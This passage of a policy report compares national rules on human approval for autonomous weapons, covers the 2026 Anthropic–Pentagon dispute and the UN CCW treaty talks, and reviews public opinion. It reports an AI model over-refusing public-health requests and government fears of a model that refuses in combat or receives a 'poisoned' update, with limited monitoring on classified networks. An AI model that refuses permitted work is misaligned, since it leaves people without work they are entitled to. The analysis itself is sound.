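### The rules side by side

The table compares declared policy, not practice.

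| Country | Who must decide | About what | When | Who can waive it | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023 text) | Senior officials; commanders and operators must be able to use "appropriate" judgement | The type of weapon; the use of force | Before development and before fielding; no fixed point in an attack | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review | They can read the rule, but it does not require publication of reviews or waivers |
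| United Kingdom | People in an unspecified role | The use of weapons that select and attack targets | Depends on the context | The policy phrase names nobody | Parliament can question ministers, but has few details of particular attacks |
| China | A person able to intervene, at least in principle | Weapons that meet its narrow description | At some point during the mission | No public procedure | Hardly |
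| Russia | People, in a form the state chooses | The weapon's operation | Not specified | The state sets its own standard | Hardly; most evidence comes from wreckage |
| Israel | An analyst | Each proposed target | Before the attack | No public procedure | They rely on leaks and the military's own account |
| Ukraine | An operator, as reported | The last stage of an attack | Before the drone chooses a target by itself | Apparently the defence ministry | Very little during the war |

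Israel's stated rule comes closest to requiring a specific approval, and Ukraine's reported ban has a similar aim. The American rule is weaker in this respect, but its procedure is much more open. The public has little way of knowing whether officers keep a government's promise, however strict, if nobody can inspect its records.

### How easily a war could loosen the rules

The United States could relax its policy without a new law. Senior officials could approve more autonomous weapons under the existing procedure, or the deputy secretary could waive the review. Officials could also decide that a lower level of human judgement was "appropriate". The department could also rewrite the directive, which the president has ordered it to do within 90 days.

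Reviews can also become much faster while remaining compulsory. In September, Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that calls for legal reviews within ten days of reviewers receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and that commanders should treat delay as a risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a change creates a new risk.

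These measures are reasonable for a base under attack, and the department says they do not change the rules on using such weapons. They also mostly concern defence against machines, where automation is easiest to justify. But if the Pentagon applied the same approach to drones that hunt lorries, a reviewer with doubts would have ten days to resolve them, and refusing would take more paperwork than agreeing.

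Britain could reduce human involvement with the fewest changes to its rules, because ministers or officers could decide that a dangerous context made less involvement appropriate. Ukraine's ban is clearer, but the ministry that imposed it could lift it, and officials have reportedly discussed doing so. If the officers' accounts from Gaza are accurate, Israel's requirement can weaken without any formal change when commanders want a large number of targets. China and Russia have published too little for outsiders to notice if they relaxed their rules.

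All these rules are easier to loosen than a technical restriction or a treaty would be. That flexibility is useful for missile defence, but a government could also use a missile emergency to justify relaxing the rules for slower attacks on land.

### The law that applies whatever the directive says

Even if governments withdrew every directive on autonomous weapons, the law of armed conflict would still require their forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and no US deputy secretary of defense can waive those duties. The American directive also requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war, a point the US Department of Defense repeated when it announced the 2023 text.

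Commanders are also responsible for what they order, and the doctrine of command responsibility can make them liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A signed waiver does not excuse an officer who sends a drone into a crowded street knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

This reply shows that relaxing a directive would not make every attack lawful, but the law contains no explicit rule that a person must approve each target. Watts quotes the American delegation to the UN talks, which pointed to decades of "substantial State practice" in using autonomous functions in weapons. A government can therefore stop requiring human approval for each target and still argue that it is obeying the law.

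Responsibility is also hardest to enforce when a weapon acts autonomously. A court would need to know what the commander expected and what the weapon detected, but an autonomous drone may leave no video, and armed forces often investigate themselves. Command responsibility mainly covers crimes committed by subordinates, and a machine cannot commit a crime.

Britain long considered existing law sufficient. UA.News reports that Britain has now joined other states in examining whether the law needs further development, which could lead to a binding agreement.

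## Limits set by the companies that supply the AI

Governments can loosen their own rules on military AI, but private companies make much of the software and can attach conditions to its use. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went to court after the company insisted on two such conditions. One barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which was similar to the limit in the Clancy argument.

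### What a supplier can enforce

Suppose an army wants a language model to choose targets for the drone on the supply road, but the model's developer objects.

The company can refuse the contract. It then has nobody to monitor, but it also has no say in what the army uses instead.

A company can sell its AI model under terms that forbid autonomous attacks. It can look for users who break the terms when the model runs on its own computers, but usually not when the model runs on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic cannot see what military users type. A monitoring program gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything.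 The court therefore called the terms "a purely contractual limit". If a military unit broke them, Anthropic would probably find out only from a leak or from an official who chose to tell it.

The company can also train the model to refuse certain tasks, and these refusals work even on a network the company cannot reach. But the model has to recognise the forbidden use, which the wording of a request may not reveal. "Which of these five vehicles looks most like a rocket launcher?" is the same question whether an officer will read the answer or a drone will act on it. A model that refuses too readily also hinders legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

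Finally, the company can keep the power to cut off access as long as the model runs on computers it controls. Once a copy of Claude runs on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, according to evidence the government did not rebut. The company can still withhold the next version, which affects the customer little at first but more as the old model falls behind its rivals.

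### Google and Project Maven

Google helped analyse drone footage for Project Maven. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw because it "should not be in the business of war". Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that a dozen employees resigned and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition. On 1 June an executive reportedly told staff that Google would not seek to extend its work on Maven, although it would finish the existing contract, which ran until 2019.

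Google argued that it was only helping Maven with image recognition. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* replied that a company cannot ensure that a program built for a harmless purpose will not later help to kill people. Maven's expansion from labelling video to proposing targets supports that worry, though most of the expansion happened after Google left.

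A week after the announcement, Google published principles for its AI work. It pledged not to pursue technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but said it would continue working with armed forces in other ways. The word "directly" arguably allowed Google to continue the work its staff had protested against, because software that labels a lorry does not directly injure anyone.

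CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018) criticised Google's withdrawal from Maven. It noted that the protesters were 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees. It also argued that armed forces would adopt AI anyway and would need talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits. It was right about adoption, since Palantir took over the work and Maven went on to do far more than it had in 2018. It is impossible to know whether Google's engineers would have made Maven safer.

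Google removed its voluntary weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, which it could do without anyone else's consent. A year later, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist for limits on how the US military could use its Gemini models, similar to those Anthropic was defending, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026).

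### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Unlike Google's protesters, Anthropic wanted military work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon still awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By January 2026, the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and both prohibitions remained.

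That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Its chief executive explained why in a public statement on 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He argued that such weapons also lacked the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they would need did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

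This limit was narrower than the publicity suggested. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. A drone that attacks unless its operator objects might therefore have been acceptable. The terms also allowed analysis that helps an officer choose targets, so Claude could be used alongside Maven during the Iran campaign without breaking them. Because the objection was mainly that the software was unreliable, it would weaken as the software improved.

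### What the Pentagon wanted

On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that none of the department's many other suppliers had raised such concerns or would ever have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

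If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that its product was essential.

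Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the dispute was less about what the military would do than about who could forbid it. But a spokesman's post does not bind the department, and "human involvement" could mean only that a commander sent out a drone for the night. Under "all lawful uses", the military would be limited only by the law and the Pentagon's own directive as they stood at the time, and the directive lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons.

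Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, gave a more practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting to call the company "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, the department had good reason to object, because the crew of a ship under missile attack has no time to call a supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military operations.

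Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. The court record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

### The ban and the lawsuits

Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Claude was still in use when the war with Iran began the next day.

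Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Its only detailed justification was a four-page memorandum written the day before, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company on 26 March, but in April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

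| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must that person have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Result | The label and the wider ban were unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude |

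Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but she objected to the sweeping penalties and found the security rationale implausible. In mid-March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin also noted that officials had kept discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

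Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority of the D.C. Circuit that the law at issue covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that training Claude to refuse tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

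The courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin found that it could not enforce its military terms by technical means, while Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Much of the difference is about timing, because Anthropic cannot change a model after the military has installed it but decides how to train the next one. Katsas worried that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" as a result. That fear is reasonable for a missile defence system, although the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it and could look for such refusals.

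On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the D.C. ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

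### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so it applies to OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as well as Anthropic. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" without further conditions has agreed to let the military use its model in any weapon, including autonomous ones, that the law and the Pentagon's reviewers allow. If the department later relaxes its directive, the limits on how it can use the supplier's model relax too.

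OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the department was breaking with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to Anthropic's staff that later leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. OpenAI was gaining business as his own company lost it, so his account needs independent support. Still, any such layer on a classified network has to detect what an answer will be used for, as does a model trained to refuse requests. The layer's value also depends on who can switch it off.

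Some of these companies' employees wanted firmer limits. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Hehir counts 1,035 employees of the two companies among those calling for strong rules on military AI, far fewer than signed the letter at Google alone in 2018.

### Whether a company should set the limit

Voters cannot remove a chief executive who sets limits on military AI, as they can a president. AFPI, a conservative think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit case, argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In practice, an army that buys from five companies could also face five sets of limits, any of which might change with a new owner or board.

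Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. His argument on autonomous weapons concerned what the product could do. Similarly, a manufacturer can rate a crane at five tonnes without deciding what its customers may build. In an email to Michael in January, he said that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". This argument applies less well to the ban on mass surveillance, which he defended mostly by appealing to democratic values.

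A developer usually knows more about its model than a customer does, because it trained the model and has watched it fail in many settings. But a crane's load rating comes from a test that others can repeat, whereas Amodei's statement gives no error rates for Claude as a target selector, so outsiders have to trust the company or run their own trials. The Pentagon could run such trials, and might find that Claude was good enough to recognise incoming missiles but not to pick out a rocket launcher among lorries. A limit based on those results would be easier to defend than a blanket ban or permission for "any lawful use".

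Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, have warned that no developer can promise to make its products safely if the Pentagon can blacklist a company for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is a much weaker justification for stopping contractors from using Claude for non-defence work. It would also be stronger if Congress had debated the matter, because one cabinet member set the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum. A company's knowledge of its model is a good reason to let it warn customers and decline unsuitable work, but not to let it decide on exceptions during a battle.

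### When the customer can go elsewhere

Anthropic kept its two conditions even though it estimated that doing so could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. No public evidence shows that the military used Claude in a fully autonomous weapon, but Anthropic has no way to check. The conditions applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon remained free to build such a weapon with another company's model.

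One company's refusal therefore matters most when its product is hard to replace. Claude seems to have been fairly hard to replace, since the department allowed itself 180 days to remove it and Michael went on negotiating after the ban. That leverage fades as competitors catch up, and then the limit holds only if every capable company refuses. If four companies could do the job, and each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing whatever the others did, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With eight such companies, it falls to 17 per cent. An army can also avoid needing any supplier's agreement by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run.

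Refusals could still slow an army down. After Google left, Palantir needed about six months to develop its pilot system, and a delay like that gives legislators some time to act. If all the leading companies refused, the effect would be greater, but each would know that the first to give in could win the contract.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it even harder for a supplier to maintain its limits on use. If the ruling stands, a company that sets a limit only in a contract cannot stop a breach on a classified network. If it trains the limit into the model, the model may refuse prohibited uses there, but the Pentagon can cite that training as grounds for excluding the company.

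## International negotiations and public opinion

A military can get around a company's limits on AI by switching suppliers, and a government can rewrite its own directive. A treaty could bind many governments at once, so that an army could keep requiring human approval without expecting its rivals to stop. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. The CCW restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, and a new protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

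### How one state can block a result

CCW members decide by consensus, so the chair adopts a text only if no state objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it, however many others support it. Delegates therefore spend much of their time looking for wording that the least willing state will accept.

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the existing draft, including 66 CCW members. That is just over half of the CCW's 128 members, enough to win a majority vote but not to overcome a single objection.

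A state can also use procedure to hold up the talks. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers' participation, so the delegates met informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024).

The consensus rule keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, and a treaty without them would not cover many of the weapons that matter. Even South Africa, which wants negotiations to start, has warned against moving them to another forum. But the rule also lets any state block a treaty, and a state that expects to gain from autonomous weapons has little reason to stop objecting.

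Progress has been slow as a result. At the 2021 review conference, members did not launch treaty negotiations and agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. Two years later, they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a list of recommendations, so states that wanted either could take part.

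### The September agreement

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that the law of war applies to it. It requires "control and human judgement" as a way of complying with the law, lists ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and deals with responsibility.

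The description of an autonomous weapon matters most for the Clancy argument. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks, even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Under that wording, the drone that hunts rocket launchers overnight is an autonomous weapon even though a commander approved its mission, because advance approval does not substitute for a person's choice of target. The adopted wording may differ, since Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

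The agreement left out a lot. Before the final session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The draft had also dropped an earlier restriction that limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Austria, Switzerland and Panama regretted the gaps in the adopted report, with Panama citing the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

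Italy's delegate said that people could exercise this control "directly or indirectly". If "indirectly" includes an order that a commander gave hours earlier, armies need to do little more than they already do to meet the requirement for control.

### What the November conference decided

The seventh review conference opened on 16 November and ran past its scheduled end into the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that, according to diplomats who spoke to reporters, Russia's procedural objections had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled.

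The proposal failed. Members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported.

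Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Campaigners said the mandate had been watered down.

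The decision is a modest advance on 2021 because the experts now have to draft a text by a deadline. But it puts no new limit on any weapon in the meantime, and in 2028 a single state can still prevent the text from becoming binding.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block a resolution, but its disarmament resolutions are not binding. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. A News reported that, according to the ICRC, 163 states supported it. In the corresponding committee vote in November 2025, 156 states voted in favour and five, including the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024.

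The gap between 163 states in New York and about 100 in Geneva suggests that many governments will support a general call for rules but not press for a binding treaty soon. Ukraine needs autonomous drones more than almost any other country, but it was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, which cites The Guardian.

### What each proposal would require of human approval

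The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, within strict operational limits.

Under these rules, the Ukrainian test in which ten quadcopters reportedly attacked everything they saw would have been illegal. Sending a drone to find propane tanks at a petrol station would also have been illegal, because a propane tank is not military by nature.

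The ICRC argues for protecting people specifically, partly because surrender is difficult to recognise. It also argues that police forces could adopt weapons built for war, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify these weapons.

Even so, the proposed ban, which would protect soldiers on foot, would not stop machines from selecting targets with people in them. A tank is military by nature, and an autonomous weapon that destroys one will usually kill the crew.

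In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI that more than 50 states later endorsed. It calls for legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, testing, training on automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Its advantage over the CCW talks is that it also covers decision-support systems such as Maven. But a government can follow every recommendation and still let a weapon choose its targets.

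Other states prefer to rely on existing law. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages. India warned against stigmatising new technologies. Supporters of this position can also argue that a treaty written around today's drones may soon be outdated.

Austria replied that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that the user of such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when or where, which is the more serious problem for existing law.

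| Approach | Who chooses when the target is a person? | Who chooses when the target is a tank? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC's proposed treaty | A human | The weapon may, within strict limits | Binds states that join |
| Elements agreed in September | Unsettled: "control and human judgement" | Unsettled: the same phrase | None so far |
| American-style declaration | The weapon may, under a responsible chain of command | The same | None |
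| Existing law | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Already binds all states |

Of the four proposals, only the ICRC's would require a person to choose the target in some kinds of attack. None would make the Clancy argument's limit law for every lethal attack, unless approval given in advance counts.

### Why inspectors could not easily check

A drone that waits for its operator's approval does so because its software requires it. An engineer could remove that requirement in an afternoon without changing the drone's appearance. This would make a treaty requiring human approval harder to verify than nuclear arms treaties, which relied on inspectors counting missiles and launchers that a country cannot alter overnight.

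The main difficulty in inspecting drones for forbidden software is that an army could install approved software before the inspection and replace it the next day. The number of drones is a smaller problem. If an army has a million drones and 1 per cent of them contain forbidden software, inspectors who examine 1,000 chosen at random have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of missing every altered drone.

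Inspectors would first have to study the software, and few armed forces would show a rival how their weapons recognise targets, because the rival could use that knowledge to fool those weapons. Inspectors could then take a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. They would still need proof that the drones ran the same program in combat.

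Records of each approval would help investigators after an attack if the army could not forge them. A drone's hardware is weaker evidence, because an antenna shows that the drone could have received an approval after launch but not that anyone sent one.

A ban on certain target profiles would be somewhat easier to check than a rule requiring human approval. If the target list that investigators reported finding in Zaporizhzhia had included "person", that would have been strong evidence of a forbidden design. Wreckage seldom shows whether an officer approved the strike. An army could still encrypt or erase the code, or claim that the software recognised people in order to avoid them.

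Negotiators already disagree about software updates. At the September meeting, the United States and France both listed the review of modified systems as a question that needed more work. The United States also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges could make rivals slightly more confident that each will keep requiring human approval, which matters for mutual restraint, but they rely on governments telling the truth.

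### Lessons from blinding lasers and landmines

A treaty can work without inspections. In October 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have used such weapons widely.

Circumstances favoured a ban on blinding lasers. Hardly any army had fielded them, so few had to give up a weapon they relied on. The ban was also narrow enough to let armies keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy shortly before the agreement, which removed an important obstacle to consensus.

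Anti-personnel mines were already in use around the world. CCW members tightened the rules on them in 1996 but could not agree on a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the convention. In December 1997, 122 states signed it. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

The campaign against mines had evidence that anyone could understand, because mines kept maiming farmers and children years after a war ended. Many generals could also accept giving up a cheap weapon of limited value. Mines are physical objects that a government can count and destroy, and treaty members have destroyed more than 50 million from their stockpiles.

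That treaty has since weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect by February 2026. Ukraine, also a member, declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. These governments had accepted the ban when war seemed unlikely, but abandoned it when they thought it would put them at a disadvantage against Russia, which had never joined.

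Few of the conditions that helped bring about those bans apply to autonomous weapons. Armies already use some of these weapons and expect to benefit from using more, and major producers oppose binding rules. Evidence of harm is also harder to collect. A mine victim's injury shows what caused it, but investigators needed wreckage, code and expert analysis to argue that software had chosen the target in Zaporizhzhia.

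The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best parallel for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Like the laser ban, it would prohibit only one use of a technology, so a navy could keep its automatic missile defences. However, small drones commonly target foot soldiers in Ukraine, and an army that expects to use autonomous drones this way would give up much more by accepting a ban than armies gave up in 1995.

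Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW, InfoCom reported. They could follow Canada's example or use the General Assembly, where a majority launched the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would have a similar weakness, although it could influence what its members buy and what they will do alongside allies. Because the Geneva talks require consensus, each of those three states can block a treaty there, and supporters may eventually have to choose between weakening the treaty to include them and going ahead without them.

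### A narrower promise about nuclear weapons

Several governments have committed more firmly to human control of nuclear weapons than of any other weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them.

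The joint statement with China covers only the decision itself, so it would allow an AI system to assess the warning of an attack and recommend a response. The 2022 wording also covers actions that inform the decision, which is important if leaders have a few minutes to respond and depend on software to know what is happening.

These remain political statements, without a treaty or inspections to back them. Russia joined neither statement. Congress gave the American position some support in its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which says that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Apart from this provision, a new leader could easily drop a predecessor's promise.

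Nuclear weapons are an unusually easy case for human control because launch decisions are rare and enormously important, and leaders have strong reasons to keep them for themselves. These conditions do not apply to a cheap drone attacking a lorry, so the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons is weak evidence that governments would accept a requirement for human approval of ordinary strikes.

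### What people in nine countries accept

Governments might keep to the limit if voters demanded it. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, before the war with Iran and before the Pentagon banned Claude.

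Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The three non-lethal uses were finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Participants also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

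The table gives average answers for seven of the countries.

| Country | Find supply routes | Identify air-strike targets | Destroy enemy units without a human | Agree that machines should never decide on life and death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
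| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom.

Americans strongly agreed, on average, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, but they also gave a slightly favourable rating to a machine that destroys enemy units by itself. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the question about the machine described a defence system and "enemy units" rather than people. Respondents may have imagined something closer to Phalanx than to a drone searching a town. It is also easy to agree with a principle when the question mentions no drawbacks.

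Opposition to lethal autonomy is mostly limited to weapons that attack without a human. When the researchers combined the six ratings into one score and accounted for people's other attitudes, those who objected to lethal autonomy on principle gave almost the same score as those who did not. The objectors did give lower ratings to the fully autonomous system considered alone.

General views of AI mattered much more. Support for military AI was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point on a scale of willingness to use military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points. They may have considered AI powerful and not wanted rivals to be the only ones with it, but the survey did not test this.

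The averages probably make the public look a little more decided than it is. In France, 28.5 per cent of participants said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating, so the averages may overstate support. The survey also did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India.

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested whether a rival's behaviour changes people's minds by giving randomly chosen groups of Americans different information. Participants became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use such weapons to protect American forces. The study is ten years old and covered only one country,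 but *Beyond Killer Robots* cites more recent research by DiGiuseppe and colleagues with similar results.

If that result still holds, public opposition is weakest when support for the limit matters most. A government that wanted to drop human approval would probably say that the enemy had already done so, as a British official did in June, and many voters might be persuaded.

The survey results in *Beyond Killer Robots* suggest where a government would meet resistance. Openly fielding a weapon that kills without human involvement could be unpopular, especially in Britain. Letting software propose targets for an officer to approve would probably cause little protest, even if the officer had only a few seconds for each. But opinion surveys cannot show what governments will do. The paper did not study whether ministers or generals pay attention to public opinion, and most people rarely think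 about how an army selects its targets.
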